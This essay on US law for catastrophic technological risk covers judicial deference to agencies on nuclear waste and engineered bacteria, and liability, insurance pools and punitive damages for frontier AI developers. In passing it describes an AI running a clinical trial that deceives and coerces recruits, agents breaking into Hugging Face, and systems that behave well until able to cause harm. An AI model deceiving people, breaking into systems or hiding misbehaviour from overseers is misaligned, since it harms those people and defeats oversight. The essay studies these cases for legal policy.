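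The same ruling covered two planned reactors in Michigan. A safety committee's report had mentioned "other problems" with large reactors without describing them, and the appeals court wanted an explanation that a layperson could understand. Rehnquist wrote that undoing years of review over this omission "borders on the Kafkaesque". He reasoned that other public reports described the problems and that nobody had asked the committee to explain them. He also wrote that Congress had chosen "to at least try nuclear energy", and that federal judges could not reopen that choice while reviewing an agency's decision.

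*Vermont Yankee* ended Bazelon's approach but left most of Leventhal's in place. The D.C. Bar describes Leventhal as the main author of the requirements that an agency disclose the data behind a rule and respond to significant comments. Courts still enforce both. Rehnquist also sent the waste rule back for the appeals court to check whether the evidence supported it.

That dispute reached the Supreme Court five years later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing, had put the environmental effects of nuclear fuel into a table for its licensing boards to use. The Commission assumed that nothing would escape from the most dangerous waste after burial in a bed of salt, so it entered zero in the table. It admitted that water might get in and carry radioactive material out, but thought this unlikely. The D.C. Circuit objected that the zero prevented this uncertainty from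 affecting decisions about individual plants.

The justices again reversed unanimously in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council*. O'Connor (1983) gave three reasons for upholding the figure. First, the Commission had adopted it for a limited purpose and was studying waste storage separately. Second, the table exaggerated other dangers, for example by assuming that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before anyone sealed the site. Third, the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

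The point about exaggeration is weak. Gas that escapes in the first 20 years and water that leaks out 10,000 years later would harm different people in different ways, so overestimating one does not make up for underestimating the other. O'Connor's argument about the frontiers of science is harder to assess. A judge has least to add where only a few specialists understand the subject, but the specialists also know least there, so an untested assumption is more likely to be wrong.

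Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, found it almost inconceivable that waste would decide whether a single plant got its licence. He wanted the Commission to ask openly whether it should license any reactors before it knew how to dispose of their waste, instead of settling the question in a table. A danger shared by many projects can easily escape judgment this way, because it is too small to decide any one case and nobody has to add it up across all of them. The same could happen with a long series of virus experiments.

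Courts can sometimes force an agency to consider the larger question. The United States still has no permanent repository for waste from its nuclear power stations. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider what would happen if the country never built one, and the Commission stopped issuing final reactor licences for about two years while it did so.

### Engineered bacteria in an open field

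*Baltimore Gas* protects an agency that has considered a danger and explained why it is small. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, had not done that when it approved what would have been its first outdoor release of genetically engineered bacteria. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California had altered bacteria that help frost form on plants. They wanted to spray the new version on potatoes, tomatoes and beans, hoping it would displace the natural kind and protect the crops.

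NIH's expert committee at first supported the experiment by only seven votes to five. After the scientists cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee approved the experiment by 19 votes to none. But its minutes contained only one sentence on whether the bacteria might spread, which NIH had identified as a potential hazard in 1976. In that sentence, the committee noted that few bacteria would survive the journey, using wording taken almost word for word from the scientists' own application.

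In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*, Wright (1985) upheld an order stopping the experiment until NIH assessed it properly. He pointed out that NIH had considered how many bacteria might travel but not what they might do on arrival. Wright did not decide whether the bacteria were dangerous, but he needed enough biology to see that a small number of survivors did not settle the question, because a few can multiply. Leventhal had asked judges to learn roughly that much science.

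The court lifted a wider ban on approving other releases, because NIH could still assess each one adequately. Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but criticised the environmental groups that had sued. NIH had invited comments on the experiment, and the groups had sent none. MacKinnon thought the committee had good reason to see no risk, since very similar bacteria already lived in the area. He also feared that opponents would cripple genetic engineering through delay.

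Later events partly support him. The EPA became responsible for approving such tests, and the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986) records that a court upheld its permit for one of them. Scientists sprayed frost-preventing bacteria outdoors in 1987, three years after the Californian experiment was due, and found no ecological damage. But local opposition caused some of the delay, and NIH could probably have written an adequate assessment in much less time than it spent defending the one it had.

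A plaintiff today could not count on the same order. Wright treated the lack of a proper assessment as an irreparable injury, but in 2010, in a case about genetically engineered alfalfa, the Supreme Court held that judges cannot presume that a missing environmental study justifies an injunction. He also relied on federal regulations that treated highly uncertain effects as a reason to prepare a full environmental impact statement, but the White House council that wrote those regulations withdrew them in 2025.

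### Law for the judges, science for the agencies

Until 2024, judges also deferred to agencies on questions of law. Under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court ruling, they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still expressly leave a decision to an agency.

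For technical risks, this gives judges more control over words like "endanger" and "unreasonable risk". A court hearing the leaded petrol case today would not defer to the EPA's reading of "will endanger", although Wright thought that reading was correct anyway. Once a court holds that such words cover a tiny chance of an enormous loss, a later administration cannot simply reinterpret them. But if the court holds that they do not, the agency cannot act on the danger until Congress changes the law.

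The following year, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on environmental studies. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. The D.C. Circuit cancelled the approval because the board's environmental statement, at more than 3,600 pages, did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. All eight justices who took part voted to reverse, three of them on narrower grounds. Writing for the other five, Justice Brett Kavanaugh held that courts owe an agency "substantial deference" on how detailed its statement should be, and that the agency need not study separate projects that its decision makes possible. He added that even a flawed statement should not stop a project unless better information might have led the agency to refuse it.

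The ruling concerns environmental impact statements, and Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standards or announced new ones. But Kavanaugh cited *Baltimore Gas* as "black-letter administrative law", and the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* takes that citation as support for deference on scientific questions.

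The part about separate projects could matter most for catastrophic risk. An agency that approved a power line to an AI data centre could argue that any danger from the models trained there was an effect of a separate project. NIH could not have used that argument, because the spread of bacteria from a test field is an effect of the test itself.

The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* presents the two decisions as complementary, with courts deciding what statutes mean and agencies taking the lead on technical judgments. The Harvard Law Review's comment on the railway case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), doubts that the line between them is clear. Kavanaugh accepted that the meaning of a "detailed" statement is a question of law, but within a few sentences he treated the amount of detail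 as the agency's choice. Whether a question is classed as legal or technical can now decide a case, though it seldom mattered before 2024. The comment cites a study of EPA and labour cases in which judges upheld the agency about 64 percent of the time, whether they were reviewing its legal interpretation or its reasoning.

Legal questions are hard to separate from scientific ones when courts review decisions about technical risks. When the EPA decided that a "significant risk" was enough to endanger the public, it was both interpreting a statute and judging how much danger people should accept. A judge could call that decision a scientific judgment in order to uphold the rule, or an error of law in order to overturn it.

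An agency can also lose for leaving a gap in its explanation. In *Ohio v. EPA*, decided the day before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court voted five to four to pause a plan to reduce smog that drifts from one state into another. The EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, but court orders had already kept 12 of them out. The majority thought the agency had probably failed to explain why the same limits would make sense for the remaining states. Justice Amy Coney Barrett argued in dissent that the limits depended on what pollution controls cost and achieve in each industry, so the number of states made little difference.

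In the majority opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch repeatedly called the pollutant nitrous oxide (laughing gas) instead of nitrogen oxides. The Court quickly corrected the error, which did not affect the reasoning and which any chemist who read a draft would have caught. The disagreement with Barrett is more troubling, because the result depended on how the plan worked. Even on a seemingly procedural question, such as whether an agency explained its decision, a judge who misunderstands the subject may see a gap where there is none.

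Suppose Congress required a federal licence for any experiment that could "endanger the public". A court would review the main disputes in different ways:

| Dispute | What the judge would do |
|---|---|
| Does "endanger" cover a one-in-a-million chance of mass death? | Decide independently, unless the statute leaves the decision to the agency |
| Is the chance really one in a million? | Accept the agency's estimate if it is rational |
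| Did the agency answer a serious criticism of its safety tests? | Send the decision back if it did not |

### Agencies that run the experiment themselves

Courts have most reason to defer to an agency when it is judging somebody else's project. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, looks at agencies that judge their own projects. His two case studies are NASA's use of plutonium to power spacecraft and the Department of Energy's collider at Brookhaven. The EPA and the Food and Drug Administration often act against a private company's product over a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, whereas Brookhaven's reviewers at first accepted far worse odds for the whole Earth. By the time Johnson wrote, the laboratory had upgraded the collider without a new safety assessment.

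Johnson traces the lack of legal control to two statutes. People can sue the federal government only where it has consented, and the Federal Tort Claims Act gives consent for some kinds of negligence. But under that act courts can only award money after an accident. They can't issue an injunction to prevent one. The act also excludes policy decisions, such as how much risk to accept. The Administrative Procedure Act deals mainly with agencies that make rules or decide individual cases, and an agency that switches on its own machine does neither. Some of the act's general clauses could cover the machine, but Johnson thinks they make it too easy for a court to decline to review the case. Congress passed both acts in 1946, before federal agencies ran many large experiments. Opponents therefore sue under the National Environmental Policy Act instead, as they did against NASA's Cassini probe.

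Johnson wants courts to hear these cases without deferring to the agency. He argues that agency scientists are prone to misjudge the risks of their own work and, like Posner, doubts that politicians will take such strange dangers seriously. The agency's conflict of interest is a strong reason for judges to stop deferring, since they defer partly because they assume the agency has no stake in the answer. But judges would still lack the physics expertise to assess the risk themselves, so they would have to rely on someone else's assessment.

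In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its licensing work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. NIH had a similar conflict when it both funded and supervised genetic research. If an outside body had to approve an agency's most dangerous experiments, judges would have a neutral assessment to review and could continue to defer.

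### Technologies that nobody licenses

In the United States, judges have no official decision to review for most frontier AI. A company needs a federal licence to run a nuclear reactor and federal approval to sell a new drug, but no agency has to approve an AI model before a company trains or releases it. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but they do not need the state's permission to train or release a model.

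In the case about frost-preventing bacteria, the court could stop the University of California only because the university received NIH money for genetic research and therefore needed NIH's approval. A company without such funding would not have needed that approval. Some companies submitted experiments to NIH voluntarily, and the trial judge refused to block NIH's approval of those experiments because he doubted that he had jurisdiction. Opponents of an AI model would face a similar obstacle if its developer had submitted it for government testing voluntarily.

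The Supreme Court lets courts order an agency to act only when the law requires the agency to take a specific step. Massachusetts won its climate case partly because the Clean Air Act already covered air pollutants and told the EPA how to decide whether to regulate them. Congress has passed no comparable law on losing control of AI. If an agency stretched an older statute to cover that risk, courts would not defer to its interpretation under *Loper Bright*. The agency would also have to satisfy a 2022 ruling that requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

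A licensing law would give judges a decision, written reasons and a body of evidence to check. But developers would find it easier than the public to use the courts. A company denied a licence would have an obvious injury and could sue at once, while a resident who feared the model would still have to pass the test for standing. Congress could reduce this imbalance by making the agency publish its safety evidence and let outside experts question it before granting a licence. Under *Vermont Yankee*, judges cannot add such steps themselves.

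## Liability after the harm and where it stops working

Even where no agency licenses a technology, the people it injures can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives its developer a reason to be careful. No official has to work out which precautions the developer should take.

Judge Learned Hand put the duty of care into a formula in 1947, in United States v. Carroll Towing, after a barge with nobody aboard broke loose in New York harbour and sank. An owner should take a precaution if

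B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident without it, and L is the loss if the accident happens. Suppose sealing the leaking dam would cost $1 million and remove a 1 in 100 chance of a flood that would do $200 million of damage. The expected loss is $2 million, so an owner who leaves the leak is negligent. If the repair cost $3 million, the owner could reasonably leave the leak, and the villagers would bear their own losses from a flood.

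Under strict liability, the owner pays for the flood in either case. In theory this does not change the decision about the repair, because an owner would not spend $3 million to avoid an expected bill of $2 million. It can change whether the owner keeps the reservoir, since the owner now has a reason to drain it if it earns less than the expected flood damage. American courts apply strict liability to some defective products and to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting.

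The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to blasting, so that developers would be liable for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an interview, he argues that negligence would rarely help victims, because they would have to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe. In negligence cases, courts also don't usually ask whether someone should have undertaken the activity at all, such as whether a careful driver should have stayed at home.

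Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that releasing a dangerous product can itself be negligent. In 2014 Pennsylvania's supreme court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Her argument is a good answer to the claim that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a model, but victims would still have to persuade a jury that the danger outweighed the model's benefits.

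Under strict liability, customers pay higher prices to fund a company's liability insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, points out that many victims already have health insurance, so these customers are partly buying the same cover twice. Strict liability could leave them worse off unless the added safety is worth more than the extra cost. The argument applies best to ordinary injuries, because a health insurer could not pay for a catastrophe either.

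### When lawsuits are enough

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1984 article by the economist Steven Shavell, argues that liability has the advantage when the people who create a risk understand it better than regulators do, and that regulation has the advantage when those people could not pay for the harm or might never be sued for it. Shavell adds that administrative costs generally favour liability, because a regulator has to check everyone while courts deal only with those who cause harm.

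Weil's main reason for relying on liability is that AI developers know far more about their models than any government does. But a company can know more than its regulator and still know very little about an unprecedented danger. The prospect of a lawsuit may even discourage it from finding out. Ramakrishnan explains that a safety test that reveals a danger can later help victims prove that the model caused their injuries and that the company knew of the risk. Drug and chemical companies have the same reason to avoid testing, but regulators can order them to test, a power no American agency has over frontier AI.

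Whether victims can identify who harmed them depends on the technology. A burst dam has an obvious owner, but a virus that escaped from a laboratory may look like a natural one. Publishing an AI model for anyone to download can be riskier than running it on the developer's own servers, and it can also make harm harder to trace. A developer that runs the model itself can record how people use it, but if it publishes the model, the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attackers used. Ramakrishnan notes that this gives developers a perverse reason to publish. Negligence law at least partly offsets this incentive, because a jury can find the company negligent for an unjustifiably risky release.

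### A company that cannot pay

Suppose a company has $10 billion in assets and sells a product with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $1 billion, but the company's is only $10 million, because it can't lose more than it has. If a $100 million precaution would remove the danger, the public would benefit from it, but the company would expect to lose money by paying for it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, because it could not pay in full the damages a court might award.

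Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles this problem better than strict liability. A disaster bankrupts the company under strict liability however careful it was, but under negligence a company that took reasonable care may keep its assets. Ramakrishnan's example is a developer that has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion of harm. The first three columns below come from the example, and the last two add each regime's cost to the expected loss that remains.

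| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Total cost to the company under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime is best for society, but under strict liability the company chooses the basic one. If courts instead apply negligence and accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the company will adopt the advanced regime, because spending $50 million and avoiding liability is cheaper than paying a total of $60 million.

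Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would also give the company a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but on these figures that incentive is too weak. If courts required it, the company would save money by choosing the basic regime and risking bankruptcy, so strict courts could end up making the company less safe than lenient ones would.

The leading AI developers have more to lose than the companies in these examples. Investors were expected to value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026). But much of that value depends on hoped-for future profits, and a catastrophe could destroy it before any victim collected damages. Shareholders can lose their investment but do not have to pay the victims themselves.

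### Nuclear power's insurance pool

In 1957, companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would cover only $60 million. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required reactor owners to buy that insurance, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped everyone's liability for an accident at the total of $560 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with payments from the industry.

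People living near reactors that Duke Power was building in North and South Carolina argued that the cap on liability for nuclear accidents deprived them of property without due process of law. A trial judge agreed, partly because he thought the cap encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court reversed his ruling in Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group (1978).

The Court first accepted that the residents had standing because of the more immediate effects of running the plants, including warmer water in nearby lakes, rather than the possibility of a meltdown. It also relied on the trial judge's finding that the company would probably not have built the reactors without the cap. Standing on these grounds allowed the Court to rule on the cap on liability for a catastrophe.

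Chief Justice Warren Burger then held that the cap was a rational economic compromise. In return, victims of a major accident got a guaranteed fund and did not have to prove fault, and Congress had promised to take further action if the money ran out. Burger rejected the argument that the cap would encourage carelessness, because it did not loosen the licensing rules and an accident would still cause the utility heavy losses.

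The pool is now much larger. Reactor owners must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the large reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor (Congressional Research Service, 2025). With 95 reactors, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. A possible 5 percent surcharge would bring the total to more than $16 billion, the figure given in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Owners would pay most of this money only after an accident, in annual instalments.

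No accident has yet required the second layer. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, well within the first layer. The system has coped with an accident that released little radiation, but how it would perform in a catastrophe is unknown. The Japanese government has estimated the total cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, several times what the American pool holds.

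Critics call the cap a subsidy, because reactor owners do not pay to insure the losses above it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, points out that the cap limits what victims receive without limiting the harm. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the subsidy was probably worth less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. That estimate depends on how likely a severe accident is, which is disputed.

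Defenders reply that unlimited liability would be worth little to victims. If they had $100 billion in claims against a $10 billion utility, they could collect at most ten cents on the dollar, and might wait years for a bankruptcy court to divide the money. The pool should pay sooner, and it gives every owner a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. After Three Mile Island, the industry set up its own body to inspect reactors.

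This is a strong defence of the pool, but it supports the cap less well because it does not explain why a utility that could pay more should stop at its fixed share. The federal inspectors who remain at every plant also matter. Price-Anderson compensates victims of an industry that the government licenses, and Burger relied on that licensing when he dismissed the worry about carelessness.

Several proposals would adapt the pool to AI. In one described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), the other developers would jointly cover damages that one developer could not pay. Riskier firms would pay more, and a regulator could estimate a firm's risk from its computing power and AI revenue. Those figures are easy to check, but they reflect a firm's size more than its caution, so a cautious firm could pay as much as a reckless one of the same size. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests an insurer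 owned by the developers and backed by catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if the disaster happens.

These pools would spread the cost over a handful of leading developers rather than 95 reactors. Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) adds that an AI disaster could injure people in many countries whose courts and insurance markets differ widely, and questions why taxpayers should cover losses from a private technology that does not clearly provide a public good. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) partly answers the objection about taxpayers by suggesting that the government could act openly as the insurer of last resort and charge each developer a premium based on its risk. The premium would make developers pay for the risk they run, though it could not compensate anyone for extinction.

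### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes using ordinary lawsuits to make AI developers pay for the catastrophic risks they create. Courts can add punitive damages to a victim's compensation. Weil would have them do so when an AI system causes limited harm that could have been far worse, and base the amount on the catastrophe the developer risked.

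His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a dangerous drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. Its developers were lucky that it misbehaved in a way they could detect and stop. In Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024), each patient's punitive award is

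S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from disasters too large for anyone to pay for. CP is the patient's compensation and CT is the compensation due to all victims, so CP / CT is the patient's share. EP measures how much precautions against this kind of injury would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving the injuries would also halve that risk, and 0.2 if halving them would reduce the risk by only a tenth. EA is the average EP across all the injuries.

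Suppose the system had a one in a million chance of causing human extinction. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion, and N is $80 billion. If 200 patients each suffered $1 million of harm and EP equals EA, each would receive $400 million in punitive damages. With Posner's value of $600 trillion for human extinction, each would receive $3 million.

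The larger total would also bankrupt a company with $10 billion in assets. Weil's method moves the payment to a time when courts still function, but the amount can still exceed what a company can pay.

A court would have to estimate N as a reasonable person would have when the developer trained or released the system, based on what the developer knew or should have known. Weil suggests that expert evaluators list the ways the system could cause a catastrophe. For each, they would estimate the chance that the system was capable of causing a catastrophe that way, and the chance that it would do so if it was capable. Adding up the expected harms would give a minimum for N, because the evaluators might miss some possibilities.

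The jury should not raise the estimate just because the patients were hurt, although hindsight bias makes this hard. It would also need a value for EP, which requires knowing whether fixing the deceptive recruiting would have made the system less dangerous in general.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Hugging Face could document its repair costs, but a jury applying the formula would also have to decide how likely OpenAI should have thought a much worse attack was before it launched the agents, and whether better containment would have reduced the chance of losing control of a more capable system. Engineers could give useful evidence about containment, but estimating the probability of a catastrophe would be much closer to guesswork.

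Weil replies that juries only need to be right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. But changing only the value placed on extinction changed the awards to the patients more than a hundredfold. When awards vary that much, a few enormous verdicts make up most of the average, and appeal judges are most likely to cut those verdicts.

### Legal limits on punishing a near miss

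Most American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that a merely careless developer would not owe them, and that courts could not easily drop the requirement for AI alone. He thinks a statute is more likely to change it. Ramakrishnan suggests that existing law might sometimes be enough, because a developer would look reckless if it knew it could not reduce a serious danger and released the model anyway.

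The Constitution is a harder obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would satisfy due process. The patients' $400 million awards would be 400 times their compensation. Weil thinks a statute could help by giving companies fair warning of what they might owe.

Even with fair warning, a second ruling would remain an obstacle. In a 2007 tobacco case, the Court held that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. Juries may consider potential harm, but the Court described this as potential harm to the plaintiff. At the same value per life, a patient's own share of a one in a million chance of extinction is worth about $10. The other $80 billion is for the risk to strangers, most of whom will never know they were in danger.

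Even if courts were free to apply the formula, it would deter only dangers that first appear in smaller accidents. Weil accepts that his method would work poorly if developers expected few such warnings. A capable system might behave well until it could do serious damage, and a developer might train away visible misbehaviour without removing its cause. The formula partly guards against this, because a developer that prevents most small injuries still owes all of N to the remaining victims. But if no victims are left to sue, the developer owes nothing, so it has a strong reason to settle or conceal the last case.

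Liability also does not cover the effect developers have on each other. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil says that courts could not sensibly hold the first developer to reach a new capability responsible for accidents caused by rivals hurrying to catch up.

### What jurors do with blame

Because the punitive awards depend on the compensation, jurors' views about who is at fault matter too. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about everyday AI harms, such as a faked kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Each read two of four cases and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system. The researchers then told them that the law cannot hold an AI system at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

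In the first round, 36 percent of participants put some blame on the AI. When they had to reassign that blame, they gave part of it to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27 to 73 percent of decisions, depending on how the researchers counted. In the final round, participants learned how their percentages would affect the payments, but few changed their answers enough to alter who had to pay.

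Real jurors would deliberate together after hearing lawyers argue, and people killed in a catastrophe would mostly be bystanders with no part in causing it. But Weil's method depends on smaller cases, in which users and victims have often made mistakes. If some of the blame for an AI system's behaviour goes to a user who cannot pay, the company may owe too little to be deterred. Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect all their compensation from any company that deployed generative AI without reasonable care. The company could then try to recover part of it from the user.

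### Insurance that nobody sells

Weil would also require developers to take out insurance before training or releasing a powerful model, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that did not believe in the danger would then have to convince an insurer that the risk was low, and an insurer's business depends on not underestimating risk. Insurers could demand tests and safeguards that a regulator had not thought of.

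The market is far from able to do this. Weil said in the interview that the largest existing policies were about $10 billion. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) relays a report that OpenAI had perhaps $300 million of cover for new AI risks, and that it and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

Anthropic similarly warned investors in its 2026 IPO filing that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted by CBS News. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* adds that the company might be left with "potentially significant uninsured losses." The nonprofits suing to halt AI development cite the warning in their complaint, according to Athrappully (2026).

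Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so the statement does not show that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence that Anthropic cannot buy enough insurance, because the company has good reason to know what cover is available and no obvious reason to understate it to investors.

Some states, including California and New York, also bar companies from insuring against punitive damages, the part of Weil's method meant to represent the catastrophe. A legislature would have to change that rule and decide how much coverage to require. If it required $10 billion, developers would still have little financial reason to worry about losses beyond that amount plus their own assets. A $1 trillion requirement would amount to a ban if no insurer would sell such a policy.

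## How a judge's background shapes proposals and rulings

Judges who write about dangerous technologies seem to recommend the methods they know best, which suggests that their careers shape the reforms they propose. Similarly, Gabriel Weil, who teaches tort law, wants tort law to restrain AI developers. The separate claim that background shapes how judges decide cases matters more to the people in court.

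The evidence that a judge's background shapes rulings is much better than the evidence that it shapes proposals. Few judges have published plans for controlling technological risks, and there is little besides biography to explain the plans that exist. But judges have cast many thousands of votes, and American appeals courts generally assign judges to cases at random, which makes it easier to compare them fairly.

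### Four judges and their remedies

Posner is the clearest example. Parson calls him an "amateur economist" but does not claim that Posner's career dictated his proposals. He does point out that Posner's way of judging whether governments spend enough on preventing a disaster is a variant of Learned Hand's negligence formula. Posner had analysed that formula in a 1972 article, so he was applying to asteroids a method he had long used for ordinary accidents.

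Despite his long familiarity with the formula, Posner misapplied it in *Catastrophe* by comparing total spending with the total loss. In 1972 he had explained that the formula leads to the right amount of care if people apply it to each additional precaution and keep spending as long as another dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. Parson shows that comparing totals is reliable only if each 1 percent increase in spending cuts the probability of disaster by about 1 percent, though he was inclined to forgive the error because Posner wanted only rough comparisons.

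In *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, Posner presents antitrust lawyers' comfort with economics as a model. He had also helped to create that comfort, partly through a 1976 book on antitrust. His career explains some of his other proposals less well. For example, nothing in it explains why he proposes an international agency to secure laboratories.

Stephen Breyer taught administrative law at Harvard and worked for the Senate Judiciary Committee, where he helped prepare airline deregulation. He was chief judge of the federal appeals court in Boston when he published *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), and he joined the Supreme Court the next year.

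Breyer argued that agencies spend enormous sums removing the last traces of small dangers while neglecting larger ones. One of his examples was a toxic waste site in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year. The parties were fighting over whether to spend another $9.3 million to raise that to 245 days, though the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer blamed a cycle in which public alarm leads Congress to pass strict laws, and agencies fill gaps in the science with cautious assumptions that cause more alarm.

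Breyer proposed a small group of civil servants inside the executive branch with the authority to compare risks across agencies and shift effort to the larger risks. Its members would gain experience in agencies, Congress and the White House budget office. Breyer's own career had been similar, with moves between the Justice Department, the Senate and a law faculty.

Such a group could be useful against a danger like an engineered virus, which concerns health, farming and defence officials at once. But Breyer wanted to insulate it from political pressure, and that would make it hard for voters to correct its mistakes. His evidence was also open to dispute. He had reproduced a well-known table of costs per life saved. In 1998 Lisa Heinzerling, who later criticised Posner's method, showed that the table included rules agencies had never issued, and that some of the highest costs came from giving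 little weight to lives saved decades later.

David Bazelon, who wanted courts to insist on open procedures, had been a prosecutor and a Justice Department official before President Truman made him a judge, but his experience on the bench seems to have shaped that view more. In 1954 he wrote a ruling that broadened the insanity defence in Washington, hoping that psychiatrists would tell juries more about defendants' minds. Many psychiatrists instead announced whether the defendant was ill without explaining how they knew. Bazelon called the danger that experts would dominate public decisions "the perils of wizardry", as Donald Elliott, whom he had mentored, recalled in the Environmental Law Reporter (2001). He had used the phrase as the title of a 1974 article about psychiatry. Two years after that article, in the leaded petrol case, he wanted the EPA's experts to explain their reasoning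 too.

Harold Leventhal had worked as a lawyer for the agencies that controlled prices during the Second World War and the Korean War. Someone who has helped an agency justify its decisions knows where their weak points are likely to be. Leventhal wanted judges to look for those weak points in the evidence itself.

### Other explanations for the match

These stories are easier to tell when the writer already knows what position each judge took. If Leventhal had wanted judges to leave agencies alone, a biographer could have said that a former agency lawyer naturally trusts agencies. Bazelon had also been a government lawyer, but his story works only because it starts with the insanity cases rather than his government work. A fairer test would ask people to match the four careers to the four remedies without seeing any names. Someone guessing at random would get all four right one time in 24.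 Even a perfect score would prove little about judges in general if the four examples were chosen because the careers and remedies seemed to fit.

The period in which each judge wrote may explain part of the match between background and proposals. Elliott says that in the 1960s and 1970s thoughtful people worried that experts might overwhelm democracy, so Bazelon's fear was common. Breyer wrote when complaints about the cost of regulation were widespread. But Bazelon and Leventhal sat on the same court in the same years, so the period cannot explain why they disagreed about how to read the same studies.

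People may also choose careers that suit how they already think. Posner may have taken up economics because he already liked to weigh costs against benefits, in which case that habit led to both his career and his proposals.

The proposals may still be right. Specialists may be too quick to see the kinds of problems they were trained to find, but they also know more about those problems than other people do. Posner's training helped him notice that nobody was comparing the cost of tracking asteroids with the losses from a strike, though his career cannot show whether the comparison was sound.

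A judge's career is a useful guide to what a proposal may have left out. Posner, for example, barely counted civil liberties, and scientific mistakes can survive Bazelon's open procedures. But background does not seem to make judges overrate courts, since Breyer's plan depended mainly on civil servants and much of Posner's depended on agencies and taxes.

### Two weeks of economics

Posner's background also shaped his rulings, including the one that turned the test for a preliminary injunction into a formula. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2026) quotes a 2017 interview in which he said he would first "forget about the law" and ask what a sensible resolution of the dispute would be. An economist and a former public defender may disagree about what is sensible.

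We can't tell from one judge's history whether economics changed his decisions or merely fit the ones he would have made anyway. Ash and colleagues came closer to an answer by studying judges before and after they attended the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges, a course the legal scholar Henry Manne founded in 1976. Much of its funding came from corporations and pro-business foundations. Judges spent about two weeks at a beachside hotel, with their expenses paid, and learned about prices, property rights, regulation and basic statistics. Their teachers included the free-market advocate Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson. By 1990, 40 percent of federal judges had attended.

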